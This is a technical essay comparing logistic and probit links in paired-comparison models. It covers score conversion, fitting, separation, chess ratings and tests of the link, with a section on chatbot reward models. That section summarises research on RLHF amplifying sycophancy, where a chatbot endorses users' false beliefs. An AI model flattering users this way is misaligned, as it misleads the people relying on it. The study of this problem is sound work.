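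Matching the two formulas shows how the scores are related at the extremes. If L is the logit score and z the probit score for the same preference probability, then e^(−L) must be about equal to e^(−z²/2)/(z√(2π)). Taking logarithms gives

L ≈ z²/2 + ln(z√(2π)).

For large scores the first term dominates, so z is roughly √(2L). At p = 0.9999 this formula gives 4.29, while the true probit score is 3.72. Including the second term gives z ≈ √(2L − ln(4πL)), or 3.70. Either way, the probit score grows like the square root of the logit score, so the ratio L/z grows without limit.

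The next table applies the best-known constant, 1.702, to larger and larger probit scores.

| Probit score | Chance of an upset, probit link | Chance of an upset, logistic link at 1.702 times the score | Gap | Logistic chance ÷ probit chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 6.3 | 1 in 6.5 | 0.004 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 31 | 0.009 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 1 in 166 | 0.005 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 906 | 0.001 | 35 |

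Haley showed that the gap between the two links' probabilities is always below 0.01. The gap shrinks beyond a score of about 2, but the links' forecasts for rare events keep diverging in relative terms. Birnbaum remarked that a graph of the normal curve would serve equally well to illustrate the logistic one. This is true of graphs, where one chance in 906 and one in 31,600 both look like zero, but not of scores, which depend on how small the remaining probability is. Such differences can become visible in chess ratings, for example, because many games are mismatched.

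Upsets stay comparatively common under the logistic link because the errors follow a Gumbel distribution. A single large error in favour of the weaker option is enough for an upset. A Gumbel error exceeds a large value x with probability close to e^(−x), while normal errors of that size are far rarer.

Another explanation starts from normal noise of varying size. Bowling and colleagues note that the logistic distribution has a kurtosis of 4.2, against 3 for the normal (kurtosis measures how much of the variance comes from extreme values). Student's t distribution with nine degrees of freedom also has a kurtosis of exactly 4.2, and *A remark on the shape of the logistic distribution* (Mudholkar and George, 1978) showed that the logistic is much closer to this t distribution than to the normal. Normal noise follows a t distribution when its standard deviation varies randomly, in a particular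 way, from one draw to the next. A judge with normal errors who is careful in some comparisons and careless in others could therefore make choices that look almost logistic. The resemblance doesn't extend to the far tail, where the chance of an upset eventually falls much more slowly under the t distribution (like 1/d⁹) than under the logistic (like e^(−d)).

The cauchit link, which Tasdan includes in a comparison of link functions, has heavier tails than the logistic link. It converts a probability p to the score tan(π(p − ½)), which is 3.1 at 90%, 32 at 99% and 318 at 99.9%. Making an upset ten times rarer therefore multiplies the cauchit score by about ten, but adds only about 2.3 to the logit score.

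### The conversion curve

Since the scale factor depends on the preference probability, an exact conversion has to be a curve. The *conversion curve* takes a logit score x to the probit score with the same preference probability:

C(x) = Φ⁻¹(1/(1 + e^(−x))).

It passes through zero, because both scores are zero at p = ½, and it is symmetric in the sense that C(−x) = −C(x). Its slope is

C′(x) = p(1 − p)/φ(z),

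where p is the preference probability and z = C(x). The numerator is the slope of the logistic link at x and the denominator is the slope of the probit link at z. At zero this is 0.25/0.399 = 0.627, the reciprocal of 1.596. The slope is 0.51 at a preference probability of 90%, 0.37 at 99% and 0.25 at 99.99%.

The curve of probit score against logit score is concave above zero, so equal steps on the logit scale become smaller and smaller steps on the probit scale. It is convex below zero, so the steps also shrink as the preference against an option approaches certainty. Converting logit scores to probit scores therefore pulls in the extremes at both ends, and converting back stretches them out.

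Bowling and colleagues' work gives a handy formula for the reverse direction. They varied the constant k and recorded where the stretched logistic curve crossed the normal one. Each crossing is a point at which that k is exactly right, and plotting k against the crossing points showed that the required constant rises with the square of the score. They then tuned the coefficients to keep the largest error in probability as small as possible, and arrived at

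logit score ≈ 1.5976z + 0.07056z³.

The formula's largest error in probability is 0.00014, nearly 70 times smaller than with the best single constant. Dividing the formula by z gives the scale factor needed at each point, 1.5976 + 0.07056z². The two coefficients are close to those in the power series of the exact conversion around zero, which begins 1.5958z + 0.0727z³, so the bend is already present in the middle of the scale, though it is too slight to notice there. The formula is less reliable for extreme scores. At p = 0.9999 it gives a logit score of 9.57 instead of the true 9.21, because the resulting error of 0.00003 in probability has little effect on the criterion that Bowling and colleagues used.

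No constant factor converts probit scores to logistic scores exactly. If Φ(z) equalled F(kz) for every z, the slopes at zero would have to match, which requires k = 1.596, but the ratio at 90% is 1.71. Adding a constant to the scores can't fix this, because both scales already put 50% at zero. Nor can choosing a separate factor for each person, if the same person has some mild preferences and some near-certain ones. If someone prefers A to the baseline 60% of the time and B to the baseline 99.99% of the time, the factor is 1.60 for A's score and 2.48 for B's.

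The logit and probit scales can differ on which of two changes is larger. Raising a preference probability from 50% to 80% adds 1.39 to the logit score, while raising one from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31, so the second change is larger. In probit scores the increases are 0.84 and 0.76, so the first is larger. No scale factor can remove this difference, because multiplying by a positive constant never reverses the order of two numbers. If a rule adds one person's gain to another person's loss, whether the total is positive can therefore depend on the scale.

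## How the link shapes the scores fitted to data

If the preference probability is known, the conversion curve turns a logit score into a probit score exactly. Usually, though, an analyst has only a list of choices and must estimate all the scores from it together. The link then also determines how much each comparison counts. Fitting the same data with different links can therefore produce scores that no conversion curve reconciles, and occasionally the scores rank the items differently.

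### What each comparison contributes

The standard method is maximum likelihood: the analyst picks the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Take one comparison with score difference d, and let y be 1 if the first option won and 0 if it lost. The derivative of its log-likelihood with respect to d is

(y − F(d)) · f(d) / [F(d)(1 − F(d))],

where f is the slope of the link. The first factor is the observed outcome minus the predicted one, and the second is a weight. A positive value pushes the first option's score up and the second's down. At the best fit, the pushes on each option add up to zero.

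The logistic link has slope F(1 − F), so its weight is 1 everywhere. The probit weight is φ(d)/[Φ(d)(1 − Φ(d))], which rises as the contest becomes more lopsided. It is the number of logit points per probit point at probability Φ(d), or the reciprocal of the conversion curve's slope.

| Predicted probability that the favourite wins | Logistic weight | Probit weight | Push from an upset ÷ push from a loss at even odds, logistic | Same ratio, probit |
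|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.60 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.95 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 2.69 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 3.37 | 2.0 | 4.2 |

The last two columns remove the difference in units. Under the logistic link, an upset can push the scores at most twice as hard as a loss between equals, while the probit link has no such limit. Relative to a loss between equals, an upset of a 99% favorite counts about 1.7 times as much in a probit fit as in a logistic one, so a single upset between options with very different scores moves the probit scores further.

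The loss minimized in fitting, the negative log-likelihood, shows the same contrast. If the favourite has a large lead d and loses, the logistic loss is close to d. The probability of an upset falls much faster with d under the probit link, so the probit loss grows like d²/2. An upset at a probit lead of 6 adds 20.7 to the loss, while one at the matching logit lead (6 × 1.702, or 10.2) adds only 10.2.

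This makes the probit fit more sensitive to mistakes in the data. If an annotator clicks the wrong button on an obvious pair, the probit fit may shrink the gap between their scores, or shift several other scores, because that one answer would otherwise add a very large loss. This sensitivity is a fault only if the upset was a mistake. If the noise is normal, a genuine upset between distant options is strong evidence that they are closer than they seemed, and the logistic fit gives it too little weight.

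### Why win totals are enough for the logistic model

Because the logistic weight is 1 everywhere, the best fit makes each option's predicted number of wins equal its observed number. In the pork experiment, Judge 2 chose diet 1 in seven of its ten comparisons, five against each rival. The fitted probabilities that diet 1 beats its two rivals are 64% and 76%, so its predicted number of wins is 5 × 0.64 + 5 × 0.76 = 7. Given how often each pair was compared, the win totals determine all the scores, regardless of which opponents the wins came against.

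Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber proved in 1963 that the logistic model is the only one in which the win totals contain all the relevant information about the scores. Hamilton and colleagues give a short version of the argument. Suppose K beat L, L beat M and M beat K, once each. If all three results were reversed, each option would lose one win and gain another, so the totals would stay the same. If the totals contain all the relevant information, the two sets of results must be equally probable whatever the scores are. That requires the log-odds of K over L, L over M and M over K to sum to zero, as the logistic link implies.

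The logistic link makes a cycle of three results as likely as its reverse, but the probit link does not. Suppose K beats L with probability 90%, and L beats M with the same probability. K then beats M with probability 98.8% under the logistic link and 99.5% under the probit link. If K beats L, L beats M and M beats K, the cycle contains one large upset, M's win over K. The reverse cycle contains two mild upsets, L's win over K and M's win over L. Under the probit link, the reverse cycle is 2.4 times as likely as the first.

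In a balanced tournament, where every pair meets equally often, a logistic fit always ranks the options by wins. It makes each option's predicted total wins equal its actual total, and an option with a higher score is predicted to win more. A probit fit can rank them differently. Suppose eight options meet each other 100 times. Six are equally weak and split their contests with one another evenly. Option A beats each weak option 99 times and option B beats each of them 89 times, but B beats A 85 times. B has 619 wins and A has 609, so the logistic fit ranks B first, but the probit fit ranks A first.

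We can find which option each link ranks first by starting with equal scores for A and B. Each should then win 50 of their mutual contests and 94 of 100 against each weak option. B wins 35 more contests than predicted against A and 30 fewer against the weak options.

- With equal weights, the balance is 35 − 30 = 5 in B's favour, so the logistic fit puts B first.
- The probit weights are 1.60 at even odds and 2.11 at 94%. The balance is 35 × 1.60 − 30 × 2.11, or about −7, so the probit fit puts A first.

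The gaps are small, with the logistic fit giving B a 53% chance against A and the probit fit giving A a 52% chance against B. Both are far from the observed 85%, because no single set of scores fits these data well. If a score model with any symmetric link were exactly right, expected wins in a balanced tournament would rise with the score, and with enough data both fits would give the same order. The ranking can depend on the link here because each fit is a compromise between conflicting results.

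It is debatable whether ignoring the opponents is a virtue. The logistic model's probabilities have the greatest entropy of any that reproduce the win totals, so in that sense the model adds the fewest assumptions. Hamilton and colleagues also quote a defence of the matching rule, which is that a team's results alone cannot show that it should have won more games than it did. They reply that this overlooks the possible bias in a finite set of results.

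### How precisely the data determine the scores

The link also affects how much an analyst learns from each comparison. Han, Tang and Xu (2024), in *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models*, derive the large-sample variance of each score for a general link. It is one over the total information from that option's comparisons, and a comparison with score difference d supplies

f(d)² / [F(d)(1 − F(d))].

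Under the logistic link, the Fisher information that one comparison gives about the difference between two scores is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first option wins. It falls from 0.25 at even odds to 0.0099 at 99%. Under the probit link it falls from 0.64 to 0.072, a smaller proportional drop. Scores far from those of their opponents are therefore estimated less precisely under both links, and the loss of precision is proportionally greater under the logistic link. For example, if an option is compared 100 times with opponents whose scores are already known, the standard error of its score rises from 0.20 at even odds to about 1.0 at a 99% win probability on the logit scale, and from 0.125 to about 0.37 on the probit scale.

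When scores are widely spread, the logistic and probit models in theory need essentially the same growth in data for estimation errors to become normally distributed, provided the preference probabilities are the same. Han and colleagues show that the data must grow fast enough to offset a factor of e^(6M) for the logistic model and M⁶e^(3M²) for the probit, where M is the largest difference between true scores. The probit factor grows much faster with M, but M is in different units under the two links. When M is large, both factors are proportional to 1/u⁶, where u is the chance of an upset in the most lopsided pairing.

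In *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models*, Vojnović and Yun (2017) looked for larger differences between noise distributions. For pairs, their upper bound on the mean squared error is proportional to D², where D is the steepest slope of ln F divided by its smallest curvature over the possible score differences. When the most lopsided pairing is 99 to 1, D is 100 for the logistic link and about 42 for the probit. Dividing each D by the largest score difference on its scale gives 22 and 18, so the guarantees are close relative to the range of the scores.

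When options are nearly equal, the number of observations needed for a given accuracy is proportional to a constant, γ, that depends on the noise model. For pairs and noise of unit variance, Vojnović and Yun's formulas give γ as 1.22 for Gumbel noise, 1.57 for normal noise and 1.50 for uniform noise. The noise models differ more when a judge picks the best of k options instead of the better of two. With Gumbel noise, γ is proportional to k/(k − 1), so larger choice sets can at most halve the number of observations needed. With uniform noise, γ falls roughly as 1/k², and going from pairs to sets of ten reduces the number by a factor of 14. Vojnović and Yun confirmed the pattern in simulations with ten equally good options and 100 observations. Normal noise behaves much more like Gumbel noise than uniform noise, with only slow gains from larger sets. Their result is therefore consistent with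 Hal Stern's 1992 finding that the usual pair models predict about equally well.

### Options that never lose

Sometimes the data do not determine a score. Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, gives the simplest case, in which player A beats player B five times in a row. If p is the probability that A beats B, the likelihood is p⁵, which is largest at p = 1. Under both links, that probability requires an infinite score difference. Statisticians call this *separation*. Finite estimates exist only if every group of options has at least one win and at least one loss against the options outside it, a condition that Lester Ford published in 1957 for the Bradley–Terry model. As Fang and colleagues explain, an option that defeats every opponent violates this condition, and its estimated score increases without limit.

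Software nevertheless prints a finite number, often because it uses *regularization*, a penalty that pulls scores towards each other or towards zero. One of Glickman's methods adds a fraction δ of a win to each side of every pair. The analyst can choose δ by deciding what probability q a single win should imply, because q = (1 + δ)/(1 + 2δ). The method gives the following results for the five straight wins.

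| Probability implied by a single win (q) | δ | Fitted probability after five straight wins | Logit score difference | Probit score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 91.7% | 2.40 | 1.38 |
| 0.90 | 0.125 | 97.6% | 3.71 | 1.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.0102 | 99.8% | 6.20 | 2.87 |

Every row uses the same five wins, but the choice of δ multiplies the logit difference by 2.6 and the probit difference by 2.1, so the reported score reflects the setting more than the players. Cross-validation (choosing the setting that best predicts held-out results) may not solve this, since Glickman warns that small or highly separated data sets can contain too little information to choose δ reliably.

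The more common ridge penalty subtracts λ times the sum of squared scores from the log-likelihood. Because it acts on scores rather than probabilities, the same λ has a different effect under each link. With λ = 0.1, the five wins give A a 94.4% chance under the logistic link and 98.3% under the probit. An analyst who changes the link but keeps the default penalty therefore also changes the penalty's effect on the fitted probabilities. Fractional wins avoid this problem for a single pair because they fix the probability, and the link only converts it into a score.

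Without a penalty, the fitted gap between A and B depends on when the optimizer stops. Suppose the optimizer changes the gap in small steps proportional to the derivative. In a logistic fit, each step is then proportional to 1 − F(d), or about e^(−d), so the gap grows like the logarithm of the number of steps. Running ten times as many steps adds about 2.3 to the gap. In a probit fit, the gap grows more slowly, like the square root of twice that logarithm. Neither gap converges, but both soon grow so slowly that they appear to have converged.

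### Reward models

Separation is an occasional problem in sports data, but it is close to the normal condition for the reward models behind chatbots. A preference data set often has a single label for each pair of answers, and most answers appear in only one pair. Taken alone, every such pair is separated. The network has to score all answers with one function of their text, which prevents infinite scores unless the network is flexible enough to put the chosen answer first in every training pair. In that case, doubling all its scores always lowers the loss, so maximum likelihood has no finite solution.

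Recent experiments show signs of scores growing without bound. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) studies reward models trained on graded labels, where fitted thresholds separate grades of preference. It proves that scores and thresholds can grow together and make the loss arbitrarily low. In training without regularization, the scores of chosen and rejected answers moved apart to extreme values, even more on evaluation data than on training data. With a penalty on the thresholds, the scores stayed bounded. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes preference probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure of Bradley–Terry reward models, and adds a penalty to restrain the growth of score margins.

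*Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that applying the logistic function to a single answer's score often gives a value close to 0 or 1. This is weaker evidence of large gaps between scores, because adding a constant to every score could produce values near 1 without changing the gaps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step when a system needs a probability from a single reward score.

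Small differences in score are unreliable too. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) tested four leading reward models on prompts with several acceptable answers, which it treated as equally good. The models gave these answers different scores. Grouping the scores into clusters separated acceptable from unacceptable answers better for three of the four models.

Reward models also have to score answers unlike any in their data, because training a chatbot against the scores changes what it writes. The score difference between a new answer and an old one is then an extrapolation, often in effect a *chained score*, which is the sum of the differences along a chain of intermediate answers. If each answer in the chain is preferred to the previous one 90% of the time, three steps add up to a logit difference of 6.6 or a probit difference of 3.8. Under the logistic link, the lower-scored answer would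 then win one comparison in 730, and under the probit link, one in about 17,000. Nobody labels a pair often enough to tell which rate is right, but the size of the score still affects the training.

### When preferences do not fit the link

Contradictory preferences can make a fitted score difference misleading even with unlimited data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) constructs such a case for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. For a prompt that states a false belief, the *mean reward gap* is the average fitted score of the possible answers that agree with the belief minus that of the answers that correct it. If the gap is positive, light training to increase the reward makes the chatbot more sycophantic.

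They compare this gap with a statistic computed from people's preferences. For every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, they convert the probability that people prefer the agreeing one into a score difference, then average these differences. If the preferences follow the link used in the fit, the statistic equals the mean reward gap. Even then, it can be negative when agreeing answers win most comparisons. For example, if four fifths of the agreeing answers beat corrections 75% of the time and the rest win only 1% of the time, agreeing answers win 60% of comparisons. The average logit score difference is still −0.04, because the few large negative differences outweigh the many small positive ones. The average probit score difference is +0.07.

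Their counterexample has two agreeing answers, a and b, and two correcting ones, c and d. People prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time and c to b 64% of the time. No scores can reproduce this cycle. The log-odds statistic is +0.316, which suggests that the reward will favour agreement, but the fitted Bradley–Terry model favours correction, with a mean reward gap of about −0.066.

The win totals explain the reversal. The logistic fit has to match the agreeing answers' overall share of wins against the correcting ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears. That share is 48.4%, just under half, so the fitted gap is just below zero. The log-odds statistic is positive because b beats d 98% of the time, which gives a log-odds of 3.9 and outweighs the three pairs that favor the correcting answers. In the fitted model, b beats d only 58% of the time.

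Shapira and colleagues also prove a limit on such disagreements. If all the relevant probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, a positive log-odds statistic guarantees a positive gap whenever it exceeds the model's average error in probability divided by δ(1 − δ). This condition is hard to meet when some preferences are nearly certain, because δ must then be small. In the counterexample, δ is 0.02, so the average error would have to be below 0.6 percentage points, but it is about 17.

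## Whether data can tell the links apart

An experiment can distinguish the logistic link from the probit link because each predicts how often option A beats C from how often A beats B and B beats C. But the predictions differ noticeably only when one option almost always wins, and most experiments contain few such comparisons. Uneven noise, careless answers and disagreement between judges can also make the predictions fail, even when the link is correct.

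### The additivity test

Suppose a beats b 90% of the time and b beats c 90% of the time. Because score differences add, a link F that describes all three pairs must satisfy

F⁻¹(p_ac) = F⁻¹(p_ab) + F⁻¹(p_bc).

The two steps add up to 4.394 on the logit scale and 2.563 on the probit scale. As in the earlier example of K, L and M, item a should beat item c 98.8% of the time under the logistic link and 99.5% under the probit, so c should win 1.2% or 0.5% of the time. An experimenter who already knows the two 90% figures only has to count c's wins against a to tell the links apart.

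Call the two upset chances q₀ = 0.0122 (logistic) and q₁ = 0.0052 (probit). Suppose the experimenter tests the logistic link at the usual 5% level, and wants an 80% chance of rejecting it if the probit link is right. The standard approximation for the number of comparisons of a and c is

n = [(1.96√(q₀(1 − q₀)) + 0.84√(q₁(1 − q₁))) / (q₀ − q₁)]²,

or about 1,500. In that many comparisons, c should win about 18 times under the logistic link and 8 times under the probit. If the experimenter also has to estimate the two 90% figures, the requirement is about 2,100 comparisons of each of the three pairs.

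| Probability at each step | a over c, logistic | a over c, probit | Comparisons of a and c needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 735,000 |
| 75% | 90.0% | 91.1% | 5,300 |
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 1,500 |
| 95% | 99.72% | 99.95% | 2,900 |

Steps of about 90% need close to the fewest comparisons to tell the links apart. With 60% steps, the links make almost the same predictions. With 95% steps, their predicted chances of an upset differ by a factor of more than five, but upsets are so rare that it takes more comparisons to collect enough of them.

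In *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons*, Mosteller (1951) gives a version of the test for any number of options under Thurstone's Case V. With k options there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs but only k − 1 free score differences, which leaves (k − 1)(k − 2)/2 degrees of freedom for checking the fit. Mosteller converts each observed and fitted proportion p into the angle whose sine is √p. The sampling variance of this angle is nearly the same for every p, about 821/n in squared degrees for n comparisons per pair. He divides the sum of the squared differences between observed and fitted angles by 821/n and compares the resulting statistic with a chi-squared distribution.

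A bad result on such a test could come from any of the model's assumptions, not only the shape of the curve. In the 90% example, suppose the noise is exactly normal but is 14% larger when the judge compares a with c, perhaps because those two options have less in common. The probit score for that pair then falls from 2.56 to 2.25, and a wins 98.8% of the time, as the logistic link predicts. An analyst who assumes constant noise would reject the probit link even though the noise is normal.

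### Recovering the scores when the link is unknown

With only three options, the test can reject a particular link but not every possible link. If a usually beats b, b usually beats c, and a beats c more reliably than a beats b or b beats c, then some symmetric curve fits all three probabilities. A larger set of options leaves less freedom in choosing the curve, and a rich enough set leaves none.

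One way to tell the links apart is to find a chain of options in which each beats the previous one 60% of the time. Whatever the link is, equal probabilities mean equal score differences, so each step can count as one unit of score. Comparing later options directly with the first then reveals the link F point by point. The third option's win rate against the first is F(2), the fourth's is F(3), and so on. After ten steps, the favourite should win 98.3% of the time under the logistic link and 99.4% under the probit. After twenty steps, the chance of an upset is 1 in 3,300 under the logistic link and 1 in 5 million under the probit.

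The economist Gerard Debreu gave the general result in 1958. It assumes that whenever *a* beats *b* at least as often as *c* beats *d*, *a* also beats *c* at least as often as *b* beats *d*. It also assumes that the set of options has no gaps, so if one option beats *a* 55% of the time and another beats it 70% of the time, there are options that beat it at every rate in between. Under these conditions, the options can be given scores whose differences rank all the pairs in the same order as their probabilities, and the scores are unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

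Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, proves a similar theorem for language models, where the options are answers to a prompt. Suppose two analysts fit the same choice probabilities perfectly, using different increasing links. Each analyst's score differences must then be an increasing function of the other's. Call that function m, and take three answers where the first leads the second by u and the second leads the third by v. Differences add for both analysts, so

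m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

This is Cauchy's functional equation. If it holds throughout an interval around zero, its only increasing solutions are m(u) = au for a positive constant a. The two analysts' scores can therefore differ only in their unit and in where they place the zero within each prompt. The conversion curve from logit to probit scores fails the equation. Two logit steps of 2.197 convert to 1.282 each, or 2.56 in total, but their sum, 4.394, converts to 2.25. So the logistic and probit links can't both fit a rich set of comparisons perfectly.

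The theorem requires a lot of data in the tails. For every score difference u in the range and every small v, there must be a prompt with three answers separated by u and v, and people must compare all three pairs. When u is near the top of the range, that means comparing one excellent answer with two poor ones of slightly different quality, and detecting that difference from how rarely each poor answer beats the excellent one. The theorem assumes these probabilities are known, but estimating a 1 in 10,000 chance with a standard error of 10% of that value takes about a million comparisons. If the better answer wins all of 1,000 comparisons, the data rule out a chance of losing above about 0.3%, which puts the logit score above 5.8 and the probit score above 2.7, with no upper limit on either.

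The theorem also assumes that every prompt has the same link, and it gives no information about the curve beyond the largest score difference in the data. Winsberg and Ramsay (1981) estimate the response curve from the choices as a smooth increasing function instead of assuming its formula, but their estimate is limited to the same range. The fitted curve may extend further, but its shape there comes from the fitting method.

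### What the published comparisons found

In a passage that Yellott quotes, Thurstone suggested this kind of test, checking whether the normal distribution gave smaller prediction errors than a triangular one or some other shape. He thought a positive answer might be the most fundamental discovery yet made in psychological measurement. Critics doubted that the normal assumption could be tested at all. The psychologist S. S. Stevens called the use of variability to equalize units "a rope trick for climbing the hierarchy of scales".

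Adams and Messick addressed the charge in *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models* by stating the models' assumptions as formal axioms. Yellott also credits them with a proof that the logistic is the only distribution of error differences consistent with Luce's choice axiom on pairs. The result also follows from Cauchy's equation. Under Luce's axiom, the odds of preferring A to C equal the odds of preferring A to B times the odds of preferring B to C. The log-odds therefore add, and only the logistic link makes them proportional to the score difference.

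The difference between the logistic and probit links is testable but can still be too small to detect. In 1959 Luce published a table of predictions from the choice axiom (logistic) and Case V (probit), and Yellott describes the two sets as virtually identical for pairs. If A is chosen over B as often as B is chosen over C, the two links' predictions for A over C differ by at most about 1.3 percentage points. The gap is largest when both of those rates are 80%, which gives 94.1% under the logistic link and 95.4% under the probit.

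In 1967, the statisticians Chambers and Cox studied how to tell the logistic and probit models apart for yes-or-no data in general. They first took the logistic model as the null hypothesis and looked for the most powerful test against the probit, then swapped the two (Giles, 2016, *choosing between logit and probit models*). Both tests matter because neither model is a special case of the other. An analyst may reject one model, both or neither, and one who fails to reject the logistic model has no evidence against the probit without running the reverse test. Giles reports that the tests need relatively large samples to have appreciable power, and calls the available tools only modestly effective.

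Stern (1990), in *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models*, placed the logistic and probit links in one family. In each model, two sides score points at random times, each at its own average rate, and the first to reach r points wins. The waiting time for r points has a gamma distribution with shape r, so the probability of winning is the probability that one gamma variable is smaller than another. With r = 1, this gives the Bradley–Terry model. As r tends to infinity, it approaches the Thurstone–Mosteller model, because a sum of many waiting times is nearly normal.

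In this family, r = 2 describes a contest won by the first to score two points, which is the same as best of three. If a beats b and b beats c in 90% of such contests, c beats a in 0.9% of them, which is already nearly halfway from the logistic figure of 1.2% to the probit figure of 0.5%. Telling r = 1 from r = 2 with these options would take nearly 9,000 comparisons of a and c, even if the other two probabilities were known. Stern returned to the subject in *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992), which Hamilton and colleagues cite, along with Chambers and Cox, for the similarity between fitted models noted earlier.

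A 1976 comparison on five data sets gives some evidence against normal errors at the ends of a scale. Thurstone's Case III, in which each option has its own spread of normal errors, generally could not account for the data when the scale included one or more extreme stimuli. A model based on the beta distribution fitted all five data sets well, and did best where Case III did worst. This doesn't favour the logistic link, however. The beta distribution is confined to an interval and can be skewed, and the argument for using it was that impressions of extreme stimuli are skewed. A symmetric error distribution with longer tails would not reproduce that skew.

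### Why good fits are so common

A link can fit the middle of the range perfectly and still be badly wrong in the tails. Suppose a curve equals the logistic for preference probabilities between 5% and 95% but differs outside that range. If no pair in the data is more lopsided than 95 to 5, both curves give exactly the same likelihood, and no amount of such data will distinguish them. The logistic and probit links have a milder version of this problem because, after rescaling, they nearly coincide over that range.

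Designing an experiment to estimate scores efficiently makes the links harder to tell apart. Such an experiment should avoid lopsided pairs, since they carry little information about the scores, but those are the pairs that could test the tails of the link. In *Some problems in paired comparisons and goodness of fit for logistic regression*, Butler (1997) considered 20 teams of widely varying strength. A round-robin tournament, in which every team plays every other, was only 58% as efficient as the best design with the same number of games, because it included too many "foregone conclusions".

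Butler also simulated a design that chooses each new game to be as informative as possible given the results so far. In one run with six teams of equal true strength, early luck made some teams look weak. After 100 games, two of the apparently weak teams had played each other 14 times, but each had played one of the apparently strong teams only three times. Collecting preference data this way gives good scores from few comparisons, but very little evidence about whether the link is right for near-certain preferences.

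### When no link fits

Sometimes the data rule out every link. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, describes a 1969 experiment in which Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. Two rectangles had equal areas, and participants chose each half the time against the other. A third was slightly larger than both. They picked it 85% of the time when the other rectangle had a similar shape, but only 67% when the shapes differed. If the two equal rectangles have equal scores, any link must give the third the same win rate against both.

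The same pattern turns up in choices between lotteries and even in the mating choices of frogs. Female túngara frogs chose call B over call A in 63% of trials and A over C in 84%, but B over C in only 69%, where strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 84%. He and Natenzon's explanation is that options that differ more in kind are harder to compare. Their model divides the score difference by a distance d(i, j) between the options before applying the link:

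p(i over j) = F((s_i − s_j)/d(i, j)).

This makes links harder to test. Very different options often have very different scores, so a change in d can look like a change in the shape of F. For example, the 14% increase in noise described above hid the probit link.

In *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, Makur and Singh develop a test of whether any set of scores fits the data under a given link. They split the comparisons in half and fit the scores to one half. They use the other half to estimate the squared difference between the true and fitted probabilities, summed over all pairs. The estimate corrects for sampling noise, so chance variation in the observed proportions does not inflate it on average. They reject the model if the estimate exceeds a threshold, which they set by simulating data from models that follow the link.

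The test was applied to people's votes between chatbots on the LMSYS leaderboard, with at most 200 comparisons per pair, and repeated over many random splits. With a small number of chatbots, only about 10% of the results were above the rejection threshold under either link, but with 21 chatbots, about 60% were. For 12 basketball teams, both links fitted a few seasons of games, but the test increasingly rejected them as more seasons were added, probably because a team's strength changes over the years and a single fixed score can't reflect that.

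In both cases the two links fail together, which points to their shared assumption that each option has a single score. The test could hardly have separated them at this sample size. After rescaling, the two links differ by at most 0.0095 for any pair. With 21 chatbots there are 420 pairs, counting each order separately, so the sum of squared differences is at most about 0.038. Makur and Singh's rule of thumb sets the threshold at 0.75 times the number of options divided by the number of comparisons per pair, which is 0.079 with 200 comparisons. Even if every pair differed by the maximum, it would take more than 400 comparisons per pair to bring the threshold below 0.038. Their theory also requires all probabilities to stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1, which excludes the region where the links disagree most.

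### Chess ratings

Chess seems well suited to comparing the links, since there are millions of recorded games, many between unevenly matched players. According to Butler, Swiss tournaments sort players with equal points by rating and pair the highest-rated with the lowest-rated, so the early rounds have many large rating gaps. Arpad Elo's original system assumed that each player's performance varies normally with a standard deviation of 200 points, which gives the difference between two players' performances a standard deviation of 283. The logistic version instead gives a player with a 400-point lead ten-to-one odds.

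| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score, logistic | Same, Elo's normal version |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| 400 | 0.909 | 0.921 |
| 600 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| 800 | 0.990 | 0.998 |

About 1,100 games at a 600-point rating gap would be enough to distinguish the logistic formula's expected score of 0.969 from the normal curve's 0.983, so sample size isn't the obstacle. US Chess uses the logistic formula, while the international federation, FIDE, bases its table of expected scores on the normal curve. The usual argument for the logistic formula is that weaker players score more often than the normal curve predicts. The choice has limited practical effect because FIDE has long treated most gaps above 400 points as 400, where the two formulas differ by little more than one percentage point.

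Extra upsets at large rating gaps are weak evidence about the link, because a rating is only an estimate of strength. Suppose performances are normal, as Elo assumed, but each player's true strength differs from the listed rating with a standard deviation of 100 points. The standard deviation of the difference between two players' performances then rises from 283 to 316, and the expected score at a listed gap of 600 falls from 0.983 to 0.971, almost the same as under the logistic link.

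Draws complicate the comparison further because chess formulas predict an expected score, with a draw counting as half a win, whereas a link gives the probability of winning a contest that has no draws. *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (2025) discusses draws at length, mainly in chess. In the extension of the Bradley–Terry model that Butler uses, the chance of a draw is proportional to the square root of the product of the two players' strengths. If equal players draw a third of their games and the model matches the usual logistic formula for small rating gaps, the expected score for a 600-point rating gap is 0.960 instead of 0.969. So the treatment of draws can shift the prediction by more than half the difference between the logistic and normal formulas.

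### Pooled answers

He and Natenzon point out that a preference probability can mean two things. In psychology it usually describes variability in one person's choices, and in the economics of demand it is the share of a population that prefers one option. A population share doesn't require any noise in individual choices. If everyone is perfectly consistent but tastes differ, 64% may mean that 64 people in a hundred prefer the first option, and the link then describes how tastes are spread across the population.

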